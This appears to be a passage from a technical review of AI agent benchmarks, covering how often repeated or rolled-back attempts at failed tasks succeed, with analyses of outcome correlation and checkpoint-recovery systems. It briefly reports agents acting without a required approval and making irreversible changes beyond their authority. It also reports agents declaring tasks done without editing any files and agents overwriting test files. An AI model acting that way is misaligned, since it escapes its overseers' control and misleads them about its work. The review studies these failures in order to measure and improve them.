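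There are only 25 tasks of each kind, and Rupawalla found the differences in multi-turn pass@1 inconclusive, so the change in ranking could be luck. The difference in retry success is less likely to be luck. If we treat the tasks as a random sample, the standard error is about five percentage points for Grok's 32% and four for Sol's 11%. However, Grok also played the simulated manager and Sol did the main grading, and either role could have favoured one of them.

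Some of the repeated failures were identical down to the cent. In one single-turn task, the agent had to divide assets among three partners, including $40,000 in cash. One partner was already due to receive an unpaid debt of $275, which should have counted towards that partner's share. Gemini left the debt out in all eight attempts and Grok in seven of eight, even though they had read the record of it. Those fifteen attempts all made the same wrong payments, so a plain retry would have had little chance of fixing the error.

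### Consistency scores

Rabanser and colleagues, at Princeton University, measured repeatability differently. They ran 15 models five times on each task in the airline part of τ-bench and in GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. For each task, they calculated (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the observed success rate. Their outcome consistency, C, is the average of these scores over all tasks. A task scores 1 if every run has the same result and close to 0 if about half the runs succeed.

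C also contains the retry rate. Since (2θ − 1)² equals 1 − 4θ(1 − θ), and θ(1 − θ) is the chance of a failure followed by a success,

retry success after one failure = (1 − C) / [4 × (1 − pass@1)].

Agent A has a C of 0.04, which gives the correct 60%, and agent B has a C of 1, which gives zero. With few runs per task, the observed p̂ makes an agent look more consistent than it is. For five runs, correcting this multiplies the result by 5/4.

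They found low outcome consistency in all the models, including the most recent, and Princeton's *Key Findings* page reports a substantial gap between pass@k and pass^k for every one. It also reports that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggests this is because larger models have more ways of approaching a task. In some cases, a weak model may look consistent only because it keeps failing, since a model that fails every attempt has a perfect consistency score.

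Princeton's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists accuracy and outcome consistency for 13 agents on 26 tasks. The consistency scores are all multiples of 1/26, which suggests that they are the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed, rather than C. If so, one agent with an accuracy of 65.4% had mixed results on 18 tasks, and a retry would rescue between 40% and 60% of its failures, depending on how the successes were spread over those tasks. Another agent, with an accuracy of 32.1% and more than twice the consistency score, had mixed results on only eight tasks, and a retry would rescue between 9% and 14% of its failures.

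Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero wherever a model allowed it, so much of the variation came from sources such as rounding differences and server load. They note that this setting may overstate the reliability of agents that need a higher temperature to perform best. It may also understate how much those agents would gain from a retry.

### Do longer tasks make retries less useful?

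Khanal and colleagues tested ten open-weight models on 396 tasks, sorted by how long a person would need. Each model attempted each task three times with each of two agent designs. With the simpler design, average pass@1 fell from 76.3% on tasks of up to five minutes to 52.1% on tasks of two hours or more. GLM-4.5 Air ranked first on the shortest tasks, at 94.9%, and fourth on the longest, at 66.7%.

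The paper defines its "reliability decay curve" as pass^k by task length but plots pass@1, so the published graph doesn't give a retry rate. It also reports a "variance amplification factor", the variance of the success rate across longer tasks divided by its variance across shorter ones. This factor was above 2.3 for the four strongest models and below 1.3 for the other six. The paper treats a high factor as a sign of capability, because a strong model sometimes succeeds on long tasks while a weak one always fails.

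Most of the pattern follows from the averages alone. The variance of θ is ρ × s(1 − s), and s(1 − s) is small when nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail. DeepSeek V3 succeeded on 93.3% of attempts at shorter tasks and 83.2% at longer ones, so s(1 − s) is larger for the longer tasks by a factor of 2.2. The published factor for the variance is 2.5. For all ten models, the two factors are within about a quarter of each other.

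This is roughly what we would expect if ρ hardly changed with task length. Retries would then succeed less often on long tasks mainly because first attempts do too, not because the failures are more systematic. Three attempts per task are only rough evidence for this, and the weakest models fit the pattern least.

### What the scores leave out

pass@k assumes a perfect verifier. Chen and colleagues describe it as the result of letting an oracle that already knows the tests pick the best of k samples. They also tried picking without the tests. Codex-S, a version of Codex with extra training, solved 37.7% of problems with one sample and 77.5% when the tests picked from a hundred. When they instead chose the sample to which the model had assigned the highest average probability per token, it solved 44.5%. Without the tests, the extra samples delivered about a sixth of their potential gain.

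The partner payments in Bank-World illustrate the difficulty. All fifteen wrong divisions added up to exactly $40,000, so a bank that checked only the total would have accepted every one and never triggered a retry. The benchmark caught them because its grader had the correct amount for each partner.

A faulty grader causes the opposite error, making retries look less useful than they are. If a task's answer key is wrong, the grader fails a correct agent on every attempt, which looks exactly like a systematic failure. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in the other 24.

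Both measures are also based on attempts that start the task from the beginning, whereas an agent with checkpoints can resume partway through. Its chance of success can be very different from there. Suppose an agent has to complete ten steps and succeeds at each 95% of the time, whatever happened before. It has a 60% chance of finishing the whole task. If it fails at step six, starting over gives it the same 60% chance, but resuming just before step six gives it 77%.

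Now suppose that agent Y misreads the instructions at the first step 40% of the time, makes no other mistakes, and discovers the misreading only at step six. It also finishes 60% of its jobs and has a 60% chance of success if it starts over. After a failure, resuming from a checkpoint just before step six always fails, because the checkpoint contains the misreading. The two agents have the same pass@k and pass^k for every k, but a late checkpoint helps only the other agent.

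τ-bench has a further complication. Yao and colleagues ran the agent at temperature zero and the simulated customer at temperature one, so much of the variation between attempts probably came from the customer's wording. A rollback in the middle of a conversation would keep whatever the customer had already written, and with it part of what made the attempt go wrong.

Khanal and colleagues suggest splitting a long task into short segments and restarting the agent at each boundary. For DeepSeek V3, they estimate that this could raise the success rate on the longest tasks from 79.8% towards 92.9%, its rate on short tasks. The estimate assumes that a whole chain of segments succeeds as often as one segment. If a task had four segments and each succeeded 92.9% of the time independently, the agent would finish only 74% of the time, which is worse than not splitting the task. Retrying failed segments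 could turn that loss into a gain, but the size of the gain depends on the success rate from each checkpoint, which a whole-task score doesn't measure.

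## How often do repeated attempts at the same task fail together?

Several recent benchmarks have an agent start the same task from the beginning many times. In nearly all of them, failures cluster on particular tasks far more than they would by chance, but the size of the effect varies widely between models.

### Twenty requests in a row

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Alejandro Cuadron and Arpit Gupta of Amazon tested ten models on 280 long programming jobs from 140 open-source Python projects. Each job is a chain of 20 consecutive requests drawn from one project's history. The agent handles each request in a fresh conversation, working on the code its earlier requests left behind. An attempt succeeds if the code passes all the hidden tests after the last request. The agent can write and run its own tests, but it never learns whether its work on a request passed the hidden ones.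 Every model made eight independent attempts at every chain.

The last column below, calculated from the other two, is the share of failed attempts that up to seven plain retries would rescue.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@8 | Failures rescued within seven retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7% | 83.9% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61.6% | 82.9% | 55% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.2% | 63.9% | 23% |
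| Claude Fable 5 | 51.5% | 72.1% | 42% |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.2% | 76.1% | 51% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 51.1% | 77.5% | 54% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50.3% | 60.7% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.2% | 60.0% | 27% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 68.2% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.2% | 60.0% | 34% |

If attempts were independent and every chain had the same success rate, eight attempts would complete 99.98% of chains for Claude Opus 5.5 and 99.8% for GPT-6 Astra. The actual figures are 83.9% and 63.9%. The same assumptions give 98% even for Claude Opus 4.8, the weakest of the ten models.

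GPT-6 Astra and GLM-5.3-Flash each complete about half of their chains on a single attempt, but retries help GLM-5.3-Flash more than twice as much. The three OpenAI models have the lowest figures in the last column. It isn't clear why. Cuadron and Gupta ran those models at a very high reasoning setting, and perhaps long reasoning leads a model to the same conclusion each time, but the experiment doesn't test this.

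pass@1 and pass@8 do not determine the outcome correlation ρ exactly. If success rates follow a Beta distribution, ρ is about 0.67 for Claude Opus 5.5, 0.83 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.57 for GLM-5.3-Flash. The first retry would then succeed about 22%, 9% and 22% of the time.

An agent that has made no mistakes so far makes its first one at roughly 2–7% of requests, depending on the model and the position in the chain. If every request carried the same small risk, all 20-request chains would have about the same success rate, ρ would be close to zero, and eight attempts would complete nearly everything. Attempts fail together more often than that, so the risk must be concentrated in particular requests, as Cuadron and Gupta also conclude. At most requests the agent hardly needs a retry, but where it does need one, the retry is likely to fail.

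### Cockpits, simulated worlds and factory data

*AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how 12 models handle emergencies in a simulated cockpit, using two light aircraft. The model reads instruments and sets switches while a human pilot flies. In one task, the model has to restart a Cessna 172S's engine after it stops in flight. A model succeeds only if it reaches every goal in the aircraft's handbook procedure without breaking a safety rule. Each model attempted each of the 73 tasks three times.

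The table compares the published pass^3 with what independent attempts would give, for the three models whose weights are not public.

| Model | Success rate | pass^3 if independent | Actual pass^3 | Retry success after one failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.6% | 38% | 53.4% | 35–57% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 59.4% | 21% | 42.5% | 21–42% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 58.9% | 20% | 50.7% | 10–20% |

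The last column gives ranges because the published scores don't determine some of the counts. Qwen3.7 Max succeeded in 129 of its 219 attempts. It succeeded three times on each of 37 tasks, which accounts for 111 of those successes. The other 18 were spread over 9 to 18 tasks, depending on how many tasks had two successes and how many had one. If more tasks had mixed results, a retry would fix more of the failures.

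Even with that uncertainty, Qwen3.7 Max and Gemini 3.5 Flash clearly differ in how likely they are to succeed on a retry after a failure. Their success rates are only half a percentage point apart, but Gemini's chance on the retry is at least equal to Qwen's and possibly four times as high.

Repeated attempts at scientific modelling fail together to a similar degree. *UNSATZ* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) tests agents on 80 simulated systems, such as two populations of microbes competing for hidden resources. The agent runs experiments within a budget, then writes a small program describing how the system works. It passes if the program predicts the results of new experiments. Nine models solved between 21% and 60% of the systems. Ji and colleagues put the correlation between repeated attempts at 0.45 to 0.69, so a retry after a failure succeeds roughly a third to a half as often as a first attempt.

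Repeated attempts can all fail without being correlated. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models three attempts at each of 97 tasks, based mostly on industrial quality control. At certain points, a diagnostic shows whether the next analysis would be valid. If a measuring instrument is unreliable, for instance, the agent should stop or take another route. In matched cases, the models correctly continued 92% of the time when the diagnostic showed that the next analysis would be valid, but made the right choice only 19% of the time when it showed otherwise.

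If each attempt succeeds 19% of the time, three independent attempts would all fail 53% of the time. A frequent error will therefore recur on many retries even if the attempts are uncorrelated (ρ = 0).

### Why a fixed problem shows almost no dependence

Bay and Yearick reanalysed logs of language models that had answered the same problems many times. They found a correlation (ρ) of 0.41 to 0.61 across problems, but only 0.0007 between sessions on a fixed problem. These figures are consistent because, in the mixture model, the correlation comes from differences between problems, not from one attempt affecting the next.

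If an agent has done the same routine job hundreds of times with 90% success and fails today, a retry still has about a 90% chance of succeeding, provided nothing about the job has changed. If the agent has never tried the job before, a failure is a much stronger sign that a retry will also fail.

None of the agent benchmarks above shows how much of the correlation comes from shared tools and outside services rather than from differences between tasks.

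### Does the cause recur, or only the outcome?

The chance that a plain retry succeeds depends only on θ, whatever the cause of the earlier failures. The cause does matter for any other remedy. For example, a note correcting the agent's last mistake could fix the task if the agent makes the same mistake every time, but it may achieve little if the mistakes vary.

*Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026) gives the most direct evidence that the causes of failure recur across attempts. Four models each attempted 50 real software bugs five times, and a model's five attempts at a bug tended to either all succeed or all fail. GPT-5 submitted a fix on every attempt, but on 19 of the 50 bugs all five fixes were wrong. Those 19 bugs accounted for 68% of its failures.

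One of the bugs was in Astropy, an astronomy library, which silently converted a certain kind of array into another type when a user added it to a table. The correct fix was a four-line change that removed the conversion. In all five of its attempts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 decided instead to keep the conversion and add a warning that the behaviour would change, taking 30 to 50 steps each time. GPT-5 misread the task the same way in all five of its attempts, taking about seven steps.

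A failure can recur without a misreading. In all five attempts at fixing a bug in Matplotlib, a plotting library, Gemini 3.1 Pro repeated the same search commands until it reached the 250-step limit, and it never edited a file. Claude and GPT-5 each fixed the bug in all five of their attempts.

Mehta's more general claim, that the wrong fixes for a given bug are nearly identical, is less convincing than the case studies. GPT-5's wrong fixes for the same bug score 0.27 on one measure of textual overlap, compared with 0.01 for fixes to unrelated bugs. But any two attempts at the same bug are likely to edit the same part of the same file, whatever the reasoning behind them. Across all 50 bugs, including the ones it solved, GPT-5's fixes have an average similarity of 0.29 on what appears to be the same measure. If so, its wrong fixes are no more alike than its fixes in general.

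Mehta also asked the models to state their understanding of the bug before editing anything. GPT-5's success rate went from 44.4% to 46.0% and Claude's from 65.2% to 64.8%, so the request made essentially no difference. This would be expected if the models had misread the bug, because they would write down the same misreading.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* describes a similar case with a traceable cause. One request in a chain was for three decorators (short labels that a programmer attaches to a function), two of which had to work when used alone. The next request was for all three to work in combination, with no mention of using one alone. GPT-5.6 Sol found in the project's history that the decorators had only just appeared and concluded that there was no earlier behaviour to preserve, although it had written that behaviour itself in a previous conversation. Its new version worked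 in combination but broke two hidden tests from the earlier request.

Claude Opus 4.8 broke the same two tests in all eight of its attempts, while Claude Opus 5.5 never broke them. Only GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning was recorded, so the other models that failed may have done so for a different reason. But every attempt started from a request with the same gap, in a conversation that didn't include the earlier one. A plain retry would not change either condition.

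Repeated attempts can fail together because the model doesn't know something the task requires. In *ScienceIDE*, Geng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 85 hard tasks that involved repairing or completing scientific software, such as ocean and plasma simulations. They reviewed failures by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 and traced most of them to code that followed a different convention from the reference solution. A plain retry gives the model no new information about which convention to follow.

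In *UNSATZ*, more data would often not have helped either. In 268 of 490 failed investigations, the agent's experiments were good enough for a program of the correct form to pass, but the agent had not thought of that form. Even when Ji and colleagues recorded every hidden variable for the agents, four models failed 55 of 72 investigations.

In *DMAIC-Bench*, agents often had the knowledge they needed but still chose wrongly. They did so in 201 of the 272 decisions where they had correctly calculated a diagnostic that ruled out the next analysis. Peng and colleagues then changed the instructions to say that a justified early stop counted as completing the task. After that, the highest-ranked model chose correctly at these points 79% of the time, up from 23%, but when it should have carried on, it did so only 67% of the time, down from 82%. Much of that model's failure to stop came from the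 instructions, which would have been the same in every plain retry. The change helped most of the others much less, and 12 of the 13 still chose correctly less than half the time.

*AeroCopilotBench* suggests that repeated attempts can have the same outcome for different reasons. Yuan and colleagues found that models left out steps they had carried out in other attempts at the same task, so the models could evidently perform those steps, but not reliably. Two-thirds of failed attempts achieved all the critical goals, such as a running engine, and missed only some of the remaining ones.

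Independent random errors can look like a systematic failure. Suppose a procedure has ten steps and a model forgets each one 20% of the time, independently. It completes the whole procedure in only 11% of attempts, and three attempts in a row all fail 71% of the time, which could make it seem that the model cannot do the task. But the model completes any given step 80% of the time, so retrying from a checkpoint just before the missed step would usually fix the omission, provided that something detected it.

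Repeated attempts may also differ in details that don't affect the result. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) analysed 1,140 runs, ten for each of six models on each of 19 tasks. The agents mostly called the same tools in the same order but varied the arguments. Consistency in the choice and order of tools predicted success, while variation in the arguments was not significantly related to it. Two attempts can therefore differ in many of their tokens but still follow the same plan and fail in the same way.

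### Failures that do not repeat

The clustering is far from complete. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, up to seven retries would turn about half of Claude Opus 5.5's failures into successes. In *Confident and Wrong*, nearly a third of GPT-5's failures were on bugs it fixed in at least one other attempt. Taking the best of three attempts raised its success rate from 44% to 58%, a useful gain, though well below the 83% expected if attempts failed independently.

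Repeated attempts also give mixed results on the hardest tasks. In *ScienceIDE*, GPT-6 Astra scored 63.1%, which equals 53.6 tasks out of 85. Geng and colleagues average the repeated attempts at each task and weight all tasks equally, so the total can include a fraction of a task only if some tasks had both successes and failures.

In an earlier study by Mehta, *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), an agent was right 82–87% of the time on tasks where it took at most two different sequences of actions across its runs, but only 41–65% of the time where it took four or more. Part of this gap arises because harder tasks produce more varied behaviour. An agent that keeps changing its approach is less likely to be right on any one attempt, but a retry is more likely to turn out differently.

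The title of *No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) seems to contradict the findings above. The study covers 2,128 runs by nine models in a simulated business system. One of its 20 tasks requires a review board to approve a change, and the agent should stop and wait for that approval. Llama 3.3 70B went ahead without it in 12 of 16 runs, and Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the study, did so in 5 of 32. No model caused damage in every run of any task.

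Khurdi counts an attempt as a failure only if it does damage, defined as an irreversible change outside the agent's authority. An agent that merely makes no progress has not failed in this sense, which makes the result much easier to reconcile with the others. A model that lacks the skill for a task will fail to complete it every time, but there is no similar reason for it to cause harm every time. Harm requires a specific wrong action, which an agent can avoid in many ways, including by giving up.

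The evidence is also thin in places, since the models that Khurdi reserved for the main test produced 42 damaging runs from only five combinations of model and task. Even so, the finding is encouraging for rollback. If an agent takes a harmful action and the system can truly undo it, the next attempt will often avoid that action, even if it doesn't complete the task. At the rate observed for Claude Opus 4.6, the next attempt would avoid the action 84% of the time.

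Khurdi estimates a correlation of 0.21 for damage and compares it with 0.48 from ClawsBench, another office-work benchmark, which ran a pilot with 30 repeats per task. Khurdi notes that the two are not strictly comparable because the ClawsBench figure describes scores on a continuous scale. Both are lower than most estimates for success and failure on coding chains.

### How the measurement affects ρ

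An obvious way to estimate ρ is to calculate each task's observed success rate, find the variance of those rates, and divide it by s(1 − s). With few attempts per task, this gives too high an answer. A task with a true success rate of 0.5 will sometimes have three failures out of three, which makes it look impossible. Bay and Yearick derive the variance of the observed rate, and it follows that with n attempts per task the estimate is on average about

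ρ + (1 − ρ)/n.

Estimates of ρ are too high when each task gets only a few attempts. If attempts are independent and all tasks are equally hard, the estimate will be 0.33 with three attempts per task and 0.125 with eight. If the true ρ is 0.6, the estimate with five attempts will be 0.68. To correct the estimate, one can multiply it by n, the number of attempts per task, subtract 1, and divide by n − 1. A histogram with peaks at "none" and "all" has the same bias, since some of the tasks in the peaks belong in the middle. A model that fixes a bug 30% of the time will fail all five of five attempts about one time in six.

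More attempts per task remove this bias, but they are a poor way to measure the average success rate precisely. Bay and Yearick show that n attempts at each task are worth only

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent ones, a number that can never exceed 1/ρ. With the ρ of 0.67 estimated above for Claude Opus 5.5, eight attempts at a chain are worth about 1.4. Its 2,240 attempts would then measure the average about as precisely as 394 independent ones, giving a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. The published margin is also about 5 points. Had the attempts been independent, it would have been 2.

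The choice of tasks matters at least as much. A benchmark that keeps only hard tasks, as *ScienceIDE* does, has less variation in difficulty, so its ρ can be lower than that of everyday work. Selecting tasks after seeing the results can raise or lower the estimate. When Khurdi looked only at combinations of model and task that had produced damage, the correlation rose from 0.21 to 0.31 in one set of models and fell from 0.12 to a value indistinguishable from zero in another.

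Faulty tests usually push ρ up. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, a language model re-examined the suspicious cases among 4,787 failed requests and attributed 795 failures to hidden tests that were stricter than the written request or conflicted with it. These labels are only indicative, but if they are roughly right, about one failure in six is due more to the benchmark than to the agent.

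The making of that benchmark also shows how little a long run of failures can prove. Before assembling the chains, Cuadron and Gupta had Claude Opus 4.8 attempt each candidate request eight times, then had GPT-5.6 Sol make eight attempts at each one Opus never solved. About a fifth of the requests in the finished benchmark had gone unsolved in all 16 attempts. Before testing the ten models on the chains, Cuadron and Gupta rewrote nearly a quarter of all the requests and rebuilt the grading system. The models then passed the previously unsolved requests only about 1 to 4 percentage points less often than the others. Many of the runs of 16 failures probably had a cause that retrying could not remove but that changing the instructions or the grader did.

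## What happens when a failed agent is rolled back and tries again?

The benchmarks above repeat every task several times, whether or not the first attempt failed. Other experiments start from a failed attempt, return the agent to an earlier state and count how often the next attempt succeeds. They can also compare plain retries with informed ones from the same starting point.

### Retrying failed bug fixes

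In *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?*, Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent 75 real bugs to fix from open-source Python projects. In each attempt, the agent had at most eight turns to run shell commands or the tests that reveal the bug. An attempt succeeded if all of those tests passed at the end. The agent made six first attempts at each bug. After each failure, the researchers restored the original files and ran one plain retry and several informed ones.

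GPT-5.4 mini succeeded on 268 of 449 first attempts (59.7%), but plain retries solved only 29.8% of the 181 failures. The larger GPT-5.4 succeeded on 365 of 450 first attempts (81.1%), and plain retries solved 43.5% of the 85 failures. For both models, retries after a failure succeeded about half as often as first attempts.

A plain retry after one failure succeeds with probability s(1 − ρ), so these rates imply an outcome correlation ρ of about 0.50 for GPT-5.4 mini and 0.46 for GPT-5.4. The paper does not report these approximate values, but they follow from its counts. A later round of plain retries on most of the same failures succeeded 28% of the time for GPT-5.4 mini and 48% for GPT-5.4, which would put ρ nearer 0.53 and 0.41.

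The paper's reported correlation of 0.40 for GPT-5.4 mini measures something different, because Ye and colleagues calculated it among retries of failed attempts. This mostly excludes easy bugs, since attempts to fix them rarely fail. The remaining bugs have more similar success rates, which lowers the correlation. If success rates followed a Beta distribution with a ρ of 0.50, the correlation among retries of failures would be 0.33, a little below the measured value.

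Each of the 181 failures had five retries, one plain and four informed. All five retries failed in 63 cases and all five succeeded in 17. If every failure had been equally easy to fix, those counts would have been about 19 and about 1. Some of the 63 may be due more to the eight-turn limit than to the difficulty of the bug. The agent used every turn in 131 of the first attempts, and a retry had no more turns than the attempt before it.

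### Does a record of the failure help?

The four informed retries gave the agent different information about the failed attempt. The first included a shortened transcript. The second included a lesson that the same model had written after reading that transcript, with a proposed cause and next steps. In the third, a fixed program extracted a digest of the failing tests, the error messages and the files the agent had changed. The fourth included both the lesson and the digest.

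In Reflexion, a 2023 method by Noah Shinn and colleagues, after a failed attempt the model writes a summary of what went wrong. The next attempt starts from the beginning with that summary in its context.

The table shows the results for GPT-5.4 mini. The differences are in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| What the retry received | Failures solved | Difference from plain retry | Solved retries that broke other tests |
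|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (plain retry) | 29.8% | – | 3 of 54 |
| Transcript | 39.2% | +9.4 (−0.5 to +18.9) | 11 of 71 |
| Lesson | 37.2% | +7.2 (−2.3 to +17.4) | 3 of 67 |
| Digest | 35.4% | +5.5 (−1.2 to +12.8) | 9 of 64 |
| Lesson and digest | 39.8% | +9.9 (+1.5 to +19.1) | 16 of 72 |

Every kind of record improved the result, but none of the improvements was statistically significant after Ye and colleagues corrected for making four comparisons. The true benefit could be close to zero or nearly 20 points. Results for GPT-5.4 were similar, with a gain of 10.6 points from the transcript and an even wider interval.

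The results also changed as the experiment went on. When Ye and colleagues analysed the 46 bugs they had finished before an interruption, the transcript appeared to raise the success rate by a statistically significant 18.6 points. On the remaining 29 bugs, it lowered the rate by 5.9 points. They estimate that reliably detecting a gain of 7 points would take two to six times as many bugs.

The lesson did no better than the transcript, although writing it took an extra call to the model. In 93% of cases, the lesson named a file that the correct fix changes. But agents rarely needed that help, because in every condition at least 94% of the retries that edited anything edited the right file.

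The record mostly affected whether the agent edited anything at all. In 31% of plain retries, GPT-5.4 mini never changed a Python file, and in many of these it declared the task done anyway. With the transcript, it left every Python file unchanged in 14% of retries. Among retries that edited the right file, 44% succeeded without a record and 46% with the transcript, which is little evidence that the transcript led to better fixes. Ye and colleagues noticed this pattern only after seeing the data, and it may depend on the tight limit on turns.

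To test whether the transcript helped only by revealing that an earlier attempt had failed, Ye and colleagues ran another set of retries, some of which received just a notice that the previous attempt had not passed. GPT-5.4 mini solved 28% of failures with a plain retry, 31% with the notice and 43% with the transcript. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 48%, 41% and 58%. The notice made no clear difference to either model. GPT-5.4 mini's 12-point gain from the transcript over the notice was the only significant result among twelve planned comparisons, so the contents of the transcript probably matter.

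Some of the apparent gain disappeared when Ye and colleagues ran each project's full set of tests on the retries that had passed the bug-revealing tests. Retries that had seen the transcript or the digest broke other tests more often than plain retries did (last column of the table). If retries that broke other tests count as failures, the gain from the transcript falls from 9.4 points to 5.0 and the gain from the digest falls from 5.5 to 2.2, while the gain from the lesson stays at 7.2.

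One possible reason is that an agent writes code to satisfy particular tests when it knows exactly which ones failed. But many of the broken tests only check code formatting or timing. When Ye and colleagues ignored those tests, the transcript and the lesson gave almost equal results.

### Rolling back partway through a long job

In the bug experiment, every retry started again from the original files. AgentRewind instead lets an agent return to a checkpoint partway through a job. Zhuang and colleagues tested it on 82 long engineering assignments, each with a hidden checklist of 5 to 12 requirements. When the agent submits its work, an automatic checker describes the first unmet requirement, and the agent can continue working. The run ends when the agent meets every requirement or fails on the same one five times in a row.

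In AgentRewind, the agent decides when to roll back and how far, and writes a note to carry back to the checkpoint. Zhuang and colleagues compared AgentRewind with simpler strategies and with versions of it that each lacked one component, all using GPT-5.4.

| Strategy | Assignments completed |
|---|---|
| Continue without rollback | 62.2% |
| Restart from the beginning with notes | 78.0% |
| Roll back files and context, with notes | 87.8% |
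| Roll back files and context, without notes | 51.2% |
| Roll back files only, with notes | 65.9% |
| Roll back context only, with notes | 43.9% |

The last two rows show why a checkpoint needs both the context and the files. Rolling back only the context was the worst strategy, and it leaves the agent with a description of files that have since changed. When only the files are rolled back, the context describes work that no longer exists.

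Restarting from the beginning with notes gave more than half of AgentRewind's improvement over continuing, but the agent had to redo everything it had already done correctly. In the astronomy assignment, where one agent overwrote six test files and recovered by rolling back, another agent restarted 26 times with notes from its earlier attempts and never met every requirement. Some attempts damaged the test files, while others left out part of the paperwork. On a separate benchmark of 89 command-line tasks, agents completed 70.8% by restarting, 78.7% by continuing, and 83.1% with AgentRewind.

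To measure recovery more directly, Zhuang and colleagues took 50 runs that had stopped after five identical failures and resumed each from two identical copies. Both agents received a record of the failure and a request to try something different, but only one could roll back. The agents that could roll back completed 30% of the assignments, compared with 8% for those that could not.

Rollback helped a great deal, but 70% of the stuck runs still failed, even though the agent had notes, could return to any of up to 80 checkpoints, and had a checker that identified an unmet requirement after each submission. With a less informative checker, fewer stuck runs would probably succeed.

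### Why a restored agent may repeat itself

Rollback without notes completed 11 points fewer assignments than no rollback at all. The set-up suggests two reasons.

Zhuang and colleagues used greedy decoding, which mostly repeats the earlier attempt when the context is the same. AgentRewind resumes a run by sending the model the exact list of messages recorded at the checkpoint. Without a note, the agent will therefore tend towards the same failure, and the rollback will only have discarded work.

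The other likely reason is that the rollback deletes the checker's feedback. The checker reports an unmet requirement only after the agent submits its work, so the message comes after the checkpoint. An agent that continues can still read the message, but a restored agent without notes has to fail again to get it back.

Both explanations are inferences, and the experiment can't show which matters more. Repeating it with random sampling would help. Most of the 37-point gap between rollback with and without notes should disappear if greedy decoding is the main problem, and remain if the missing feedback is.

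In either case, the 51.2% comes from an agent that had almost no source of variation and had lost the one message that explained its failure, so it does not measure the general value of a plain retry.

### When the rollback or the notes are wrong

Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, tested a system called Rollback-Induced Reflection. A second instance of the agent's model reviews the run at intervals, or when the agent asks for a rollback, and decides whether to continue. If it chooses to roll back, the system looks for the latest checkpoint that avoids the cause of the failure. The system also keeps notes on what the agent has learned about the environment and why the last attempt failed.

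The table shows success rates on 271 tasks from ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation in which agents carry out school science experiments.

| Model | No recovery | Notes only | Rollback only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 31.4% | 34.0% | 35.4% | 36.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.9% | 70.5% | 69.4% | 76.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 70.1% | 75.6% | 74.2% | 79.7% |

Rollback without notes did slightly better than no recovery for all three models, but in AgentRewind it did much worse. One difference is that the reviewing model still had the notes when it chose a checkpoint, and only the acting agent went without them.

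Yu and colleagues conclude that rollback and notes complement each other. For DeepSeek-V3, combining them added 8.9 percentage points, more than twice the sum of the separate gains. The combined gain equaled the sum for Qwen3.8-27B and was smaller than the sum for Qwen3-14B. Both components seem useful, but only the DeepSeek-V3 results are evidence that each makes the other more effective. The differences are also small, since one percentage point is fewer than three tasks.

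The choice of checkpoint also matters. For Qwen3.8-27B, always returning to the beginning gave a success rate of 71.6%, even with notes. Choosing a checkpoint in a single step, without first narrowing the search to part of the run, gave 72.0%. Both rates are below the 75.6% that the model achieved with notes and no rollback.

Yu and colleagues also tested GA-Rollback, a 2025 method that inspects the run at intervals and restores an earlier state when it detects an unreliable step. They compared it with an agent that had no recovery mechanism, using three models on ScienceWorld, simulated household chores and GAIA's general assistant tasks. GA-Rollback did worse in seven of the nine comparisons. With DeepSeek-V3, its average success rate was 47.7%, against 62.9% without recovery.

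An unnecessary rollback discards good work and uses up some of the agent's limited steps. On ScienceWorld, GA-Rollback made about three rollbacks per task, compared with about one for Rollback-Induced Reflection. But rollbacks are unlikely to fully explain GA-Rollback's poor results. On household chores with DeepSeek-V3, it made only 0.22 rollbacks per task, yet its success rate was 23 points lower. Even if every rollback had turned a different success into a failure, that would explain at most 22 points. Something else about the method, or about how Yu and colleagues implemented it, must have hurt the agent. Since they were testing it as a competitor to their own system, the result is weak evidence against rollback in general.

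The case studies show more about how recovery fails. In one household task, an agent had to put a clean cloth on a countertop. It first picked up a hand towel, which filled its only hand, so every later attempt to pick something up returned "Nothing happens." The system wrongly concluded in its notes that the cloth could not be picked up. The fourth rollback finally returned the agent to the start with its hand empty, but its notes still listed the cloth as impossible to pick up, and it picked up the towel again.

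Here the rollback removed the original cause of the failure, but the notes reintroduced it. A plain retry from the same checkpoint might have been more likely to succeed. If the information passed to a retry is wrong and the agent trusts it, a chance failure can become a systematic one.

Notes can also be accurate but useless. In a ScienceWorld task, an agent had to make red paper and found a recipe for it, which was to mix paper with red paint. Its first attempt to pick up the paper failed, and the advice in the notes was to use the correct name or method. Over 14 rollbacks, the agent tried to look at or pick up the paper 39 times under slightly different names. It read the recipe 13 times but never tried to mix anything.

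A retry can also succeed after a wrong diagnosis. Another agent tried to pick up a battery while in the wrong room and blamed the failure on the wording of its command. The rollback happened to return it to the room with the battery, where the same command worked.

### Repairing an error without a rollback

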